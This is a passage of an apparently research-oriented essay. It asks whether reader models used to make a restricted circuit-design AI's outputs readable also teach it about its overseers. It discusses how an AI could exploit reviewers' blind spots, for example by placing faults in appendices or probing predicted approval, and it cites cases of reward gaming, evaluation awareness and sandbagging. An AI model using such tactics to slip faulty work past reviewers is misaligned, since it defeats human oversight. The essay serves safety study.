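# Do learned models of human readers teach a restricted AI system about its overseers?

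## Background: restricted AI systems, their human readers and situational awareness

A restricted AI system works only in a technical domain, such as mathematics or circuit design, and its designers try to keep it from learning about people. They hope that a system that knows little about humans will be worse at deceiving them, and that humans will have better reason to trust its work when it passes their checks. The system's overseers are the people and processes that check its outputs and can reject them, retrain the system or shut it down. They still have to read the system's work, and they can do little with an output they cannot follow.

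One way to make a restricted system's outputs readable is to train it against a model that predicts how people read. That model contains information about people, which the designers wanted to keep out of the system. It is an open question how much of this information reaches the system and whether it ever amounts to knowledge of being overseen. No published experiment seems to have tested this on a system that started without knowledge of humans. The existing measurements come from general language models, whose training text contains a lot about people, so any conclusions about restricted systems are inferences.

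### Why restrict a system

Arbital's *Behaviorist genie*, an entry in an online reference work on AI alignment, describes an AI that may model minds only in ways its makers approved in advance. Such an AI could still be extremely good with material objects and technology, but it would not understand its programmers in enough detail to manipulate them. The entry suggests two ways to build one. The system could detect when a modelling problem is turning into a problem about minds and switch to an approved kind of model. Alternatively, the makers could start from a known algorithm that does not improve itself and shape its abilities so that it never gets good at modelling people.

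The entry acknowledges that a system that cannot understand minds cannot help much with working out what humans value, or with other parts of making AI safe. A commenter on the entry would find it shocking if people accepted such a large loss of usefulness for the sake of safety. The commenter also suspects that a system that is safe only until it starts thinking about people has something deeply wrong with it anyway.

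*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) makes a milder proposal, treating narrowness as one safety measure among several. Developers can train a system on a limited dataset for a single task or distil it from a general model. They can also limit its actions, for example to driving a car or running a drug-discovery robot. The paper accepts that some risk remains. The two training routes differ considerably for the present question, because distillation uses a teacher model that has learned a lot about people. In *Just aware enough*, Meertens, Lee and Deroy (2026) give a more practical reason for specialised systems: their limited scope and success criteria make them easier to explain and monitor.

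Developers can keep knowledge of at least one topic out of a model. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) used a blocklist and a small classifier to find documents related to biological threats and removed them from the training data. According to the survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), the resulting models, with 6.9 billion parameters, did not acquire the targeted knowledge, and adversarial fine-tuning could not easily bring the capability out. Knowledge of people is much harder to filter out than virology, which is found in recognisable documents, because traces of how humans think and read run through nearly everything humans write. A restricted system would probably have to be trained on different data altogether, such as formal proofs or simulations.

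### The independent-audit argument

The central argument for the restriction comes from *Thoughts on Human Models* (2019), by Kumar and Garrabrant of DeepMind and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. They distinguish what people want on reflection from the procedures people use to judge whether they have got it, such as approving whatever looks good after a limited time with limited information. They use "human models" to mean models of these procedures. Their example is a machine-learning model that accurately predicts whether people will say yes or no to a description of an outcome.

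Suppose, they write, that developers want an advanced AI system to design the mass transit system of a new city. The developers are not certain it is safe, so they run it in a sandbox on invented city data, then on stranger invented data, and examine its designs. The designs look reasonable and come with supporting arguments and metrics. Should the developers run the system on the real city and build what it proposes?

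Kumar and Garrabrant argue that the value of reviewers' approval as evidence of a design's quality depends largely on whether the system modelled people. If it did not, it could not directly aim for the reviewers' approval, and a design that looks good to them probably looks good because it is good. If it did, its designs will suit both the city and the reviewers in many ways. Where the two differ, the developers cannot tell which one a design suits, because they have only the reviewers' judgement to go on. Kumar and Garrabrant express this through mutual information, a measure of how much one learns about one thing by observing another. Modelling humans raises the mutual information between a system's outputs and the human judgement used to audit them, which makes the audit less independent and approval weaker evidence of quality.

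They compare it to studying for an exam, where the material stands for what people actually want and past tests stand for the human model. If a student studies the material, the score is a fairly good measure of what the student knows. If the student studies past tests instead, the score measures skill at passing tests, which goes along with knowledge up to a point but becomes a less reliable sign of it as the score climbs.

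Kumar and Garrabrant expect reviewers to be fooled to the extent that a bad design that looks good is easier to produce than a good one. Where a program can check a formal proof line by line, faking a proof is about as hard as producing a valid one, so the worry mostly goes away, though the theorem may still not be the one people wanted. The worry is most serious where readers have blind spots, meaning kinds of error they systematically fail to notice.

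Leaving out human models also does not make an audit fully independent. When reviewers reject a flawed design, the developers repair the system, and after enough rounds the surviving version may be one whose flaws the reviewers miss. Kumar and Garrabrant call this outer-loop optimisation. They think it matters less than in-loop optimisation, where the system's own optimisation pushes towards approval, because the in-loop pressure is stronger and acts more often. They also acknowledge that even abstract tasks reveal a little about the people who set them.

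They do not present any of this as decisive, and they list serious difficulties with avoiding human models. It is hard to specify a useful task completely without some model of what people mean by it, and modelling humans may be the best way to perform well on many tasks. They also argue that developers should model humans very well if doing so is a good idea, and not at all if it is a bad one. Adding a partial model of human readers to an otherwise restricted system follows neither course.

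### A circuit-design system and its engineers

A hypothetical AI system designs electronic circuits. It receives a specification of what a circuit must compute, how fast and on how much power. It searches through a vast number of arrangements of logic gates, then returns a design and a document explaining it. Its developers trained it on circuit data and physical simulations, and it has never processed a sentence about people. Engineers have forty minutes to read each document, run a few simulations, and approve or reject the design. The developers use these verdicts to train the system further.

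Simulation alone cannot replace the engineers, because it covers only some of the possible inputs and cannot show whether the specification itself is right.

The best design the system finds may have forty thousand gates and no recognisable parts. Even if the design is correct, engineers who can't follow it must either reject it or approve it without understanding it. The physics of circuits doesn't favour designs that people can follow, so if the developers want readable designs, something in the set-up has to steer the system towards them.

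That push can help the engineers or hurt them. Let *p* be the share of submitted designs that are sound, *a* the chance that an engineer approves a sound design, and *f* the false-approval rate, the probability that a reader accepts an output that is wrong. By Bayes' rule the share of approved designs that are sound is then

*ap* / (*ap* + *f*(1 − *p*)).

In a hypothetical example, engineers review 200 designs, of which 100 are sound and 100 are faulty. When the designs are tangled, the engineers approve 30 sound ones and 10 faulty ones, so 75% of the approved designs are sound. If the designs become readable and the engineers approve 95 sound ones and still only 10 faulty ones, that share rises to about 90%. But if the changes that make sound designs easier to approve also lead the engineers to approve 40 faulty ones, the share falls to about 70%, lower than when the designs were tangled.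 The independent-audit argument is a reason to fear this last outcome but does not establish how likely it is.

The developers have two main options for the push. One is a reader model, which predicts what people will understand, miss, misread or approve in an output. Developers could write one by hand, as a set of rules about page length and labelling. A learned reader model instead gets its parameters from records of human reading or judging. Here the records might be several thousand past reviews, with the engineers' questions, the errors they caught, the errors that surfaced only later, and the verdicts. Such records would show what engineers overlook as well as what they understand. The developers can reward the system during training when the reader model predicts that engineers will follow a design, or they can let the system consult the reader model while it works.

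The other option is a fixed vocabulary. The designers write a set of primitives and rules for combining them in advance, and the system must use these to express its outputs. For circuits, the primitives might be adders, registers and memory blocks, and the rules might limit how many of them a module may contain and how modules may connect. An engineer who has learned the vocabulary can read any design written in it, and the system needs no records of anyone reading. However, some good designs cannot be expressed in the vocabulary, or only in a larger and slower form, and a design made of familiar blocks can still be wrong. The choice of blocks also reveals a little about the designers.

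### What situational awareness means

Safety researchers worry about situational awareness, which is broader than knowing a fact about a person, such as an engineer's habit of skipping appendices. They do not all define the term the same way.

An older form of the term, situation awareness, is familiar from aviation. Meertens and colleagues trace it to Endsley, who in 1988 described it as perceiving the relevant features of one's surroundings, interpreting them and anticipating how they may change. For AI, *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (Ngo, Chan and Mindermann, 2022) uses situational awareness for the skill of identifying which general knowledge is relevant to the system itself and its context, and applying it when choosing actions. A system with a great deal of this skill would have usable knowledge of how its human supervisors respond to its behaviour, what they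 are looking for, what sort of machine it is, how it was probably trained, and which interface it acts through. Ngo and colleagues treat situational awareness as a matter of degree that researchers can test through behaviour. They warn against confusing it with awareness in philosophy or psychology, and attributing it to a system makes no claim about consciousness.

*Taken out of context* (Berglund, Cooper Stickland and colleagues, 2023) sets a stricter standard for situational awareness in language models. A model must know in technical detail how developers build, test and deploy models like it, and must be able to recognise which of these stages it is in now. Its knowledge must also be self-locating. The paper illustrates this with an amnesiac Brad Pitt who reads in a newspaper that the actor Brad Pitt needs daily medication for a severe condition. He will not look for the pills until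 it occurs to him that he may be the man in the story. *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025) makes the same distinction between a third-party understanding of how people evaluate AI models and a first-party understanding that lets a model act differently when it is being evaluated itself.

Later work grades the notion. *The Reasoning Trap* (2026) sets out five levels:

1. The system can identify itself as an AI.
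2. It can tell contexts apart, such as evaluation and real use.
3. It understands its own training.
4. It reasons about what its outputs will mean for its future.
5. It predicts its own behaviour and models the limits of its reasoning.

Whether the circuit-design system has situational awareness depends on the definition. Suppose it has learned, and can use, something about what engineers look for in a design. That is a small amount of situational awareness under Ngo and colleagues' account but none under Berglund and colleagues' definition, because the system knows nothing about how people build AI. The five levels also fit it poorly, since a system with no concept of an AI could fail the lowest level and still be rather good at pleasing its reviewers. The accounts have enough in common for a working definition: situational awareness is knowledge that a system has and can use about itself,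 its training and its circumstances, including who checks it and how.

*A Behavioural Framework for Predicting and Understanding Loss of Control* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) counts situational awareness among the components of a system's ability to evade monitoring, along with deception, persuasion, sabotage and deliberate underperformance.

### Three kinds of fact about overseers

It helps to divide what a system might pick up about its overseers by what the information concerns.

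- *Reading facts* concern how readers process outputs. In the circuit case, engineers skim long appendices.
- *Procedure facts* concern how overseers organise the checking. The engineers have forty minutes per design, say, and run a full simulation on only one design in ten.
- *Position facts* concern the system's own place in the process. This design is under review now, and the verdict will change the system that produced it.

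These kinds of fact are not fully separate. If engineers miss errors on the last pages because their forty minutes run out, a procedure fact explains a reading fact. But the kinds differ in what they would let a system do. A system that knows appendices go unread can tell where an error would go unnoticed. It needs a position fact to connect that to its own case, just as Brad Pitt has to work out that the newspaper story is about him.

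### Fitting a fact, representing it and using it

A system's behaviour can fit a fact about its overseers even when the system contains no information about that fact. Ngo and colleagues retell an example that Amodei and colleagues published in 2017, in which researchers used human feedback to train a system to grab a ball with a robotic claw. The system instead learned to place the claw between the camera and the ball. This looked like a grasp to the human supervisors, who rewarded it. The behaviour fits the fact that the supervisors judged from a camera view, but the system need not have had any information about cameras or supervisors. Training made the claw positions that earned reward more common.

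A system represents a fact when some internal state varies with the fact and carries information about it. Nguyen, Hoang and colleagues (2025), in *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models*, looked for such a state in Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, a general language model. They built linear probes, which score a prompt by how far the model's internal activations point in a chosen direction, and checked whether the scores separated test prompts from prompts in real use. They measured the probability that a random test prompt scores higher than a random real-use prompt, where 0.5 is chance. The best of six probes reached 0.829 and the weakest 0.642, compared with 0.517 for random directions. So the model carries information about whether a prompt resembles a test. It is less clear that it represents the fact that it is being tested, because the probe also flagged maths questions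 from ordinary users when they looked like benchmark items.

Behavioural tests have a similar weakness. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) points out that a model may recognise a public benchmark through memorisation, and may describe its own behaviour fluently because it learned a template for such answers.

A system uses a fact, rather than just containing information about it, if changing that information changes what the system does. Nguyen and colleagues also tested this. They instructed the same model to do badly on questions about hazardous knowledge, and its accuracy fell from 58.6% to 15.6%. Pushing its activations along the probe direction recovered less than 5% of the lost accuracy, while adding a suffix to the prompt that signalled real deployment recovered 83%. So a probe can find information in a place where changing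 it has almost no effect on behaviour. This result does not show that the model ignores the distinction between testing and deployment, because the suffix had a large effect.

In the circuit case, suppose faults in approved designs cluster in the parts that the appendices document. Selection could explain this without the system having any knowledge of the review, because reviewers rejected designs with faults elsewhere and training made such designs rarer. To look for a representation, the developers could compare the system's internal states on designs headed for quick and thorough reviews. To test whether the system uses it, they could extend the review to three hours and give the system some sign of the change, without changing its parameters. If the faults move at once, the system is using a procedure fact. If they move only after the developers train the system on verdicts from the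 longer reviews, selection remains the simpler explanation.

What general language models say is another source of evidence about their situational awareness, but it has become a poor guide. Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues (2026), in *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, cite a comparison by the UK AI Security Institute of two releases of Anthropic's Claude. When asked after an interaction, Claude Opus 4.6 identified evaluations 45.5% of the time, against 12.5% for Opus 4.5. Yet it mentioned being evaluated unprompted in only 2.3% of cases, against 11.0% for Opus 4.5. Donnelly and colleagues then trained a model to mark its answers with a particular symbol whenever it recognised an evaluation, without mentioning this in its written reasoning. They tried to predict the symbol from the model's internal activations with three families of interpretability methods,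 but none did so reliably. A system that outputs only circuits cannot mention its reviewers in words, so its developers would have to rely on its designs and its internal states.

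## What a model trained to predict readers stores about them

Researchers can build a model of reading without human data, but what a learned reader model stores depends on the records it was trained on. In the circuit example, those records are the engineers' past reviews.

Some records capture much more of the reading than others. For general language models, the usual record is a comparison, which consists of a prompt, two answers, and which of them a paid rater preferred. Developers use these in RLHF (reinforcement learning from human feedback), which trains a model to give answers that people prefer. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, point out that these datasets often have timestamps and sometimes identify the rater, but usually don't record the rater's workload, breaks or earlier reading. Laboratory studies can record far more. For *Looks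 Fine to Me* (2026), researchers had 36 people oversee an AI agent on programming tasks and collected interaction logs, gaze, physiological signals and the participants' own accounts. A model could learn directly from gaze data which pages people skip, whereas with comparisons it can only infer reading habits from raters' choices.

### The prediction target and the loss

Researchers described a standard way to train such a model in *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020). Paid labellers saw two summaries of the same Reddit post and picked the better one. The researchers took a language model, added a final layer that outputs a single number *r*, and adjusted the parameters to minimise

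loss = −log σ(*r*(preferred) − *r*(rejected)),

averaged over all comparisons. The function σ turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1, so σ of the difference is the model's predicted probability of the choice that the labeller actually made. The loss is close to zero when the model was confident in that choice, and it grows the more confident the model was in the other summary.

Engineers who judge one design at a time produce a simpler record. If the model predicts approval with probability *q*, the usual loss is −log *q* when the engineer approves and −log(1 − *q*) when the engineer rejects. Neither loss has a term for whether the summary is accurate or the circuit works, so these facts affect training only by influencing the people judging.

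### Comprehension and approval

Developers can train a reader model to predict what people understand or what they approve. To predict understanding, the circuit developers might ask engineers what a circuit does when its input buffer is full, and train the model on their answers. The developers know the right answer from simulation, so they could reward documents that the model predicts engineers will understand correctly. A model of approval predicts only whether engineers will approve, so a reward based on it favours whatever they are likely to accept.

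Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Synthesizing Images on Perceptual Boundaries of ANNs*, built a small comprehension model for handwritten digits. They generated images that neural networks placed on the border between two digits, such as 3 and 5, and asked people what number they saw. After excluding inattentive participants, they had 116,715 answers from 246 people. Training networks on these answers made them about 20 percentage points more accurate at predicting what people would read in ambiguous images. Further training on one person's answers added about 5 points for that person, and it improved predictions for 241 of the 246 people. One network also became much better at predicting which images would divide people, with the rank correlation between its uncertainty and people's rising from 0.08 to 0.74.

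Wei and colleagues then used the models to steer people. They fitted models to 18 new participants, using about 500 answers from each, and generated images meant to make a specific pair of them read different digits. The share of trials in which the pair split between the two intended digits rose by only 3 percentage points. But among those trials, the share in which each person read the digit meant for them rose by 12 percentage points.

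A comprehension model also contains facts about how readers misread, which someone can use to mislead them. If engineers tend to mistake a non-standard adder for a standard one, an accurate comprehension model has to predict that error. The advantage of the comprehension target is that developers can compare the predicted reading with the truth and penalise the difference.

### Why blind spots belong to the approval target

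Let *c* be the probability that an output *x* is correct and *f* the false-approval rate. Let *h* be the acceptance rate for correct outputs, which the earlier formula for approved designs called *a*. Readers approve some outputs that are correct and some that are not, so the overall probability of approval is

*a*(*x*) = *c*·*h* + (1 − *c*)·*f*.

*EduPanel* (2026) provides measured values for two of these quantities. Experts checked an AI system's ratings of teaching videos, and researchers had planted errors in some of the ratings. The experts disagreed with 44% of the planted errors and 10% of the correct ratings, so *h* was about 0.90 and *f* about 0.56. They caught 29% of the errors that were off by two points, 41% of those off by three and 55% of those off by four, so *f* fell from 0.71 to 0.45 as the errors grew.

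The false-approval rate depends on the output. Simpler statistical models of annotators assume that a label depends only on the true answer and the annotator. *Learning from Multiple Annotators by Incorporating Instance Features* (2021) drops this assumption, because annotators' labels also vary with the item's features. For a reader model, those features include the length of a document and where it describes a fault.

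Suppose two documents describe circuit designs with the same fault. The first describes the faulty module on page 2, and the second describes it in an appendix. The reader model predicts approval with probability 0.12 for the first design and 0.68 for the second. Both designs are wrong, so *c* is zero, the term with *h* disappears and *a*(*x*) equals *f*. If the predictions are accurate, the gap comes entirely from how readers judge the documents, because the designs are equally unsound.

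Training rewards the model for storing this fact, because its loss is lowest when it predicts the engineers' mistakes at the rate they make them. If engineers do approve such designs at these two rates, a model that predicts 0.12 and 0.68 has an average loss of about 0.50 per verdict, using natural logarithms. A model that can't tell the designs apart and predicts 0.40 for both has a loss of about 0.67. A model that understood circuits perfectly and gave each faulty design a 1% chance of approval would have a loss of about 1.85.

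The model need not store the blind spot separately from its estimate of quality. A predicted approval of 0.68 could mean that 68% of such designs are sound and engineers catch every fault, or that all the designs are faulty and engineers miss most of the faults. Verdicts alone cannot distinguish the two cases. But anyone who knows from another source that a design is faulty can use the predicted approval as the false-approval rate.

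### Whether readers' mistakes are regular enough to learn

If engineers missed faults at random, *f* would be the same for every faulty design, and the model could learn little about blind spots beyond that one number. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, warn that human evaluators' biases can cause systematic errors. *Plausibility as Failure* (2025) describes one likely source of such errors. People evaluating language models' answers often skimmed or matched keywords, and they struggled to detect logical contradictions in fluent, well-structured text.

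An experiment on code review comes close to the two-circuit example. In *First Come First Served*, Fregnan, Braz and colleagues (2022) asked 106 participants, mostly software developers, to review a change spread over five files. They hid one defect in the first file and another in the last, and swapped the two files for about half of the participants. One defect was an unchecked boundary condition. Of the 56 people who had it in the first file, 39% missed it, compared with 64% of the 50 who had it in the last. Participants had the first file on screen for 8.6 minutes on average, against 6.1 for the last. For the other defect, a missing command in a list of cases, position made no statistically significant difference.

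When Fregnan and colleagues asked participants whether position had affected their ability to find the boundary defect, 72.6% said no. Participants in *Looks Fine to Me* were also often highly confident while missing defects that produced no visible failure. A model trained on what reviewers did could therefore store facts about them that they would deny in an interview.

The position effect looks weaker in everyday work. Rahman, Codabux and Roy (2026), in *Does Order Matter?*, examined 330,343 proposed code changes from 182 open-source projects and checked whether each file later needed a bug fix. The share needing a fix rose from 56.7% for files in first position to 61.5% for files in thirtieth. A later bug fix does not prove that a reviewer missed something, and files in different positions may differ in other ways. Even so, a reader model trained only on the experiment would probably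 exaggerate how much position matters to working reviewers.

### Steering people with a model of their choices

The clearest evidence that a model fitted to ordinary behaviour contains exploitable facts about people comes from *Adversarial vulnerabilities of human decision-making* (Dezfouli, Nock and Dayan, *PNAS*, 2020). The study used a game in which a person repeatedly chooses between two squares and sometimes earns a small reward. Dezfouli and colleagues trained a recurrent neural network, which carries a memory from one step to the next, on records of 484 people playing normally. The network learned to predict each person's next choice from their previous choices and rewards. Its loss was the negative logarithm of the probability it had given to the choice the person made, the same form as the loss for engineers' verdicts.

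Dezfouli and colleagues then froze this network and trained a second one, the adversary, against it. Before each choice, the adversary decided which squares would give a reward. It was trained to make the player prefer a target square, but it had to assign exactly 25 rewards to each square over the whole game, so it could not simply reward the target more often. The frozen network chose the target on 76.4% of trials. They then tried the adversary on 157 new people, who chose the target on 70% of trials. A player with no preference between the squares would choose the target on 50% of trials.

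The adversary placed rewards on the target when the player was likely to choose it, and used up the other square's rewards when the player was unlikely to notice them. No one had given it a list of human biases. Dezfouli and colleagues attribute its tactics to characteristics of human choice embedded in the structure and weights of the first network, which had at most ten recurrent cells. Dezfouli, Griffiths and colleagues had already argued in *Models that learn how humans learn* (2019) that a network trained only to predict the next choice learns to imitate the processes behind it.

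The information was specific to people. Dezfouli, Nock and Dayan trained another adversary against Q-learning, a standard algorithm that learns from rewards, and tested it on the network that imitated humans. This adversary led the network to choose the target on only 58.1% of trials, compared with 76.4% for the adversary trained against that network.

A circuit document differs from this game because the system finishes the document before anyone reads it. In the game, the first network tracked each person's choices and the adversary adjusted to them. A second experiment by Dezfouli and colleagues is closer to the circuit document. People had to press a key for common signals and not press it for rare ones, and the adversary arranged the order of the signals without any information about the individual. Participants made 11.7 errors on average, compared with 9.5 when the order was random.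 The effect was smaller than in the game, but it came entirely from general facts about people, such as their tendency to make more errors late in the task.

Such facts can also serve cooperative goals. In a third experiment, people decided how much money to entrust to a partner played by the adversary. One version of the adversary aimed to earn as much as possible, and another to make both players' earnings equal. Each moved people's choices towards its goal compared with random repayments.

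These adversaries could learn about people only from the models they trained against, so the study is more relevant to restricted systems than experiments on general language models are. However, the adversaries' whole task was to steer people, whereas a circuit-design system would mainly have to produce working circuits. Choosing between squares is also much simpler than reading a technical document.

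### Evidence from images

People and networks share some sensitivities even when no one has fitted the networks to people's mistakes. In *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception*, Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues (2023) used networks that classify photographs. They started with a photo that showed, for example, neither a cat nor a truck, and made two slightly altered versions, one to shift the networks' classification towards cat and the other towards truck. Participants saw both versions side by side for as long as they liked and had to choose the more cat-like or the more truck-like one.

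In the experiment with this design, 389 people chose the image the networks predicted about 5 to 7 percentage points more often than chance. Participants weren't just choosing the more distorted image, because their answers to the same pair changed with the question. With the smallest changes, at most 2 steps on a brightness scale of 0 to 255, people chose the predicted image on 52% of trials, compared with 85.3% for a network that had played no part in creating the images. The effect on people is real but small, and it comes from an artificial task in which neither answer was correct.

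Other studies found much less agreement. In *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?*, Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers (2020) showed people abstract patterns that a network confidently assigned to everyday categories, and asked them to pick one of four labels. People chose the network's label 49.8% of the time when the three wrong labels were random, but only 28.5% of the time when the wrong labels fitted the pattern's visible features, barely above the 25% expected from guessing. Much of the apparent agreement had come from educated guesses about colour and shape. An orange curve, for example, could suggest a table lamp as easily as a volcano, the network's label.

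Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, tested four networks trained to resist small changes to their inputs. They produced 1,008 images on which two of the networks confidently disagreed, and asked 60 people to choose between the two categories. Each network matched people's choices on 48.6% to 51.3% of trials, while the majority choice of other people predicted the same choices 85% to 87% of the time. The networks' result is partly due to the design, because if two networks always disagree, their agreement with people has to average 50%. But a network that categorized images as people do would have matched their choices well over half the time, and none of the four did.

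Reznik and colleagues also tested 17 similar networks that were not used in the search. These agreed with individual participants 67.3% of the time on average, while participants agreed with one another 81.3% of the time. A network can predict people moderately well and still fail on images from a search that targets its errors. A reader model could fail in the same way. If a system searches for designs with high predicted approval, some of the designs it finds will exploit mistakes in the model that no engineer shares.

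These results count mainly against the idea that any capable network must represent human perception accurately. The networks in both studies had learned to classify images but had not been trained on people's answers to the test images. Wei and colleagues trained networks on such answers and saw a large improvement. A learned reader model is more like their networks, though it too will be less reliable on outputs unlike those in its records.

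### From hired annotators to actual overseers

The annotators whose judgements train a reader model may not be the overseers who later check the restricted system's work, so a model that predicts its annotators well may still predict the overseers badly.

Models of choice often transfer poorly between groups. In *Modelling dataset bias in machine-learned theories of economic decision-making*, Thomas, Straub and colleagues (2024) compared networks that predict how often people will choose one gamble over another. A network trained on laboratory data had a typical error of about 7 percentage points on new laboratory problems but about 17 points on problems answered online. (These are root-mean-square errors, calculated from the reported mean squared errors.) A network trained on the online data also did worse on the laboratory problems, but by less. Thomas and colleagues accounted for more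 than half of the discrepancy by assuming that some online participants guessed and that the rest chose less consistently than people in the laboratory.

Guessing of this kind would weaken what a reader model learns about blind spots but not eliminate it. Suppose attentive engineers would approve the two faulty circuits at rates of 0.12 and 0.68, but 30% of hired annotators' verdicts are coin flips. The recorded approval rates become about 0.23 and 0.63. The model would still rank the two designs correctly, but it would understate the difference between them. Annotators who lack the engineers' training are a harder problem, because they may miss entirely different faults.

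*Learning to summarize from human feedback* followed a project in which labellers had rated a model's summaries highly while researchers thought them fairly poor. This time, the researchers gave labellers detailed instructions, answered their questions in a shared chat room and monitored their work. Labellers then agreed with researchers on 77% of comparisons, about as often as researchers agreed with one another (73%). So developers can, with effort, bring annotators' overall preferences close to their own. But two groups can agree on most comparisons and still overlook different errors, and the agreement rate would not show this.

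Another partial check is to hold back some labellers during training. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), researchers trained reward models, which predict human preferences, on some groups of labellers and tested them on others. The models were 72.4% accurate for labellers in the training groups and 69.6% accurate for those held back. The small gap is good evidence that the models had learned more than individual quirks. But all the labellers came from the same pool, so the test can't show whether the models would predict specialists equally well.

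Some of what a model stores about readers is wrong. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) varied features such as length, structure and jargon, and compared models' preferences with people's. The models' preferences contradicted the human majority's in 39.4% of evaluations, and in more than half of those involving jargon or vagueness. The summarisation model had a similar flaw. When labellers improved a summary by shortening it, other people preferred the improved version 76.4% of the time, but the model preferred it only 62.6% of the time.

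The annotator mistakes most likely to carry over to the overseers are those that people in general also make. *Learning from Crowds by Modeling Common Confusions* (2020) attributes each mistake either to a pattern of confusion common to all annotators or to one specific to the individual. A reader model trained on many annotators will mostly retain the common pattern. Part of that pattern may come from limits of attention that engineers also have, such as losing focus towards the end of a long review. Another part may come from the annotators' shared working conditions. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk hypothesize, and propose to test, that sustained stress could shift many raters' preferences in the same direction, so that averaging over them would not remove the effect.

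Of the facts a system might learn about its overseers, facts about reading probably transfer best. The code-review studies suggest that the direction of a reading effect may hold in a new setting even when its size does not. Facts about procedure transfer badly, because hired annotators and engineers have different time limits and pay. A model that has learned the effects of an annotator's ten-minute limit will mispredict engineers who have forty minutes.

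The gap almost disappears when developers train the reader model on the overseers' own past reviews, as in the circuit example. Because such a model reflects those engineers' knowledge and working conditions, it should be better at making designs readable for them, and it would also predict more accurately which faults they miss.

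## How information about readers reaches the restricted system

A learned reader model can contain a lot of information about the engineers without the circuit-design system learning any of it. Whether the system learns it depends on how the developers connect the two. The developers can have the two share weights, the numerical parameters that training adjusts. They can also use the reader model's predictions as a reward during training, or let the system query the reader model while it works. Alternatively, they can keep the reader model away from the system and use it only to choose among finished designs.

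### Shared weights

The connection is closest when a single network both writes answers and judges them. *URPO* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) trained one language model to do both. On preference data, the model ranked several answers and earned more reward the closer its ranking came to the recorded one. On open-ended instructions, it wrote eight answers, scored them itself and trained on those scores. It scored 85.15 on a benchmark for reward models, against 83.55 for a separate reward model trained for comparison. A version trained without preference data scored only 62.39, so much of the skill at judging came from that data. This design is practical for developers because they need only one model in memory and the judge can improve along with the writer.

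In a circuit-design system of this kind, whatever the network learned from the engineers' verdicts would sit in the same weights that produce the designs. The information enters whenever the developers train the network on verdicts, and it stays until later training overwrites it. The network might not use this information when it designs circuits, but there is some evidence that learning to judge work can improve the work a model produces. In *Generative Verifiers* (2024), a model wrote better solutions when its training also included examples of checking solutions. Those examples concerned correctness, so they are evidence about learning how humans read only by analogy.

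Sharing weights also changes the reader model. Chen and Pan (2026), in *Self-Verifier Capture in Unified Visual Generators*, studied image generators that also judge how well their own images match a prompt. They blocked the direct path by which the reward could train the judge. In one version the judge still shared weights with the generator, and in the other it used a frozen copy. On the same pairs of good and bad outputs, the rate at which the frozen judge scored the good one higher stayed at 81.2%, while the shared judge's rate fell to 63.0%, with chance at 50%. A circuit system that shared weights with its reader model could likewise end up containing information about the engineers while the reader model became worse at predicting them.

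A reader model can be partly separated from the system that produces designs. *Reward Guided Decoding for Generative Recommendation* (2026) describes a recommender with a scoring part that predicts clicks, follows and gifts. The scoring part trains alongside the generator on the same data, but its errors adjust only its own weights. If a reader model were built this way, training it on verdicts would not change the weights that produce designs.

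Even if two models have fully separate weights, information can pass between them when one produces training data for the other. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (2026) recounts that Cloud and colleagues found a language model could pass on its preference for a particular animal through training data, even after they had removed every explicit reference to the animal. Their results suggested that both models had to start from the same weights. In the newer experiments, the transfer did not require the models to share starting weights, training text, size or architecture. So if a model that knew about the engineers generated circuit data for the restricted system, it might pass on some of that knowledge. However, the experiments tested simple preferences in language models, and the knowledge that engineers skim appendices may not carry over through circuit data.

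### Reward during training

When the reader model only supplies a reward, the system never has access to the reader model's contents. The system submits a design with its document, the reader model returns a score, and training makes the kinds of output that score well more common. The system receives scores only during training, but their effects remain in its weights after the developers remove the reader model.

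Thinking Machines Lab's *LoRA Without Regret* (2025) shows how little information each number can carry. Its argument applies to policy-gradient methods, a common family of reinforcement learning algorithms. These methods compute each update by multiplying a direction that would make the system's latest output more likely by a number for how much better or worse than average that output scored. The direction depends only on the system and its output, so the update cannot carry more information about the reward than the number does. If the number takes one of *B* values, that is at most log₂ *B* bits, or 1 bit per attempt when there are two possible values. One of the company's experiments used 10,000 maths problems with 32 attempts each, for a total of at most 320,000 bits. By the same count, the 5.3 million attempts used to train the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1-Zero carried at most 5.3 million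 bits.

Other training methods can pass more information. Thinking Machines Lab mentions systems that also learn to predict what they will observe. Developers could also calculate how a small change to each part of a document would change the predicted approval, and train the system on those values. There is one value for each part, so together they can carry far more information than a single score. But if the reader model rejects every document equally, the score passes no information, because training cannot favour one kind of document over another.

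A reader model used as a reward also goes out of date. In Chen and Pan's experiments, generators learned to exploit the frozen judge too, and its correlation with independent scorers fell from 0.76 to 0.18 as the generator changed. Retraining the judge on its own labels helped only briefly. Developers of a circuit system would probably need fresh verdicts from the engineers, and each new batch would bring in more information about those engineers.

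### Queries at run time

The developers could instead let the system consult the reader model while it works. The system would draft a document, request the predicted approval, revise the draft and request a new prediction. Each prediction gives the system information about its readers, and the system can choose what to submit. For example, it could submit two documents about the same faulty design, one describing the faulty module on page 2 and the other in an appendix. If the predicted approval is 0.12 for the first and 0.68 for the second, the system has measured a blind spot with two queries. Written comments would give the system more information than a score.

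If the developers do not train the system on these sessions or let it keep notes, it loses the answers when the task ends. The finished document still contains traces of the answers, and a new version of the system could pick these up if the developers later train it on an archive of approved documents.

If the system continues training while it makes queries, what it learns from them can be stored in its weights. *Self-Trained Verification for Training- and Test-Time Self-Improvement* (2026) describes a test of this. A language model wrote a solution, a frozen verifier commented on it, and the model revised it over several rounds. The researchers rewarded the model only for a correct final answer. Its first attempts improved even with no verifier present, although during training it could have relied on the verifier to help fix poor ones. That verifier judged correctness, but a system trained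 with a reader model could plausibly retain what it learned about readers in the same way.

### Selection among finished outputs

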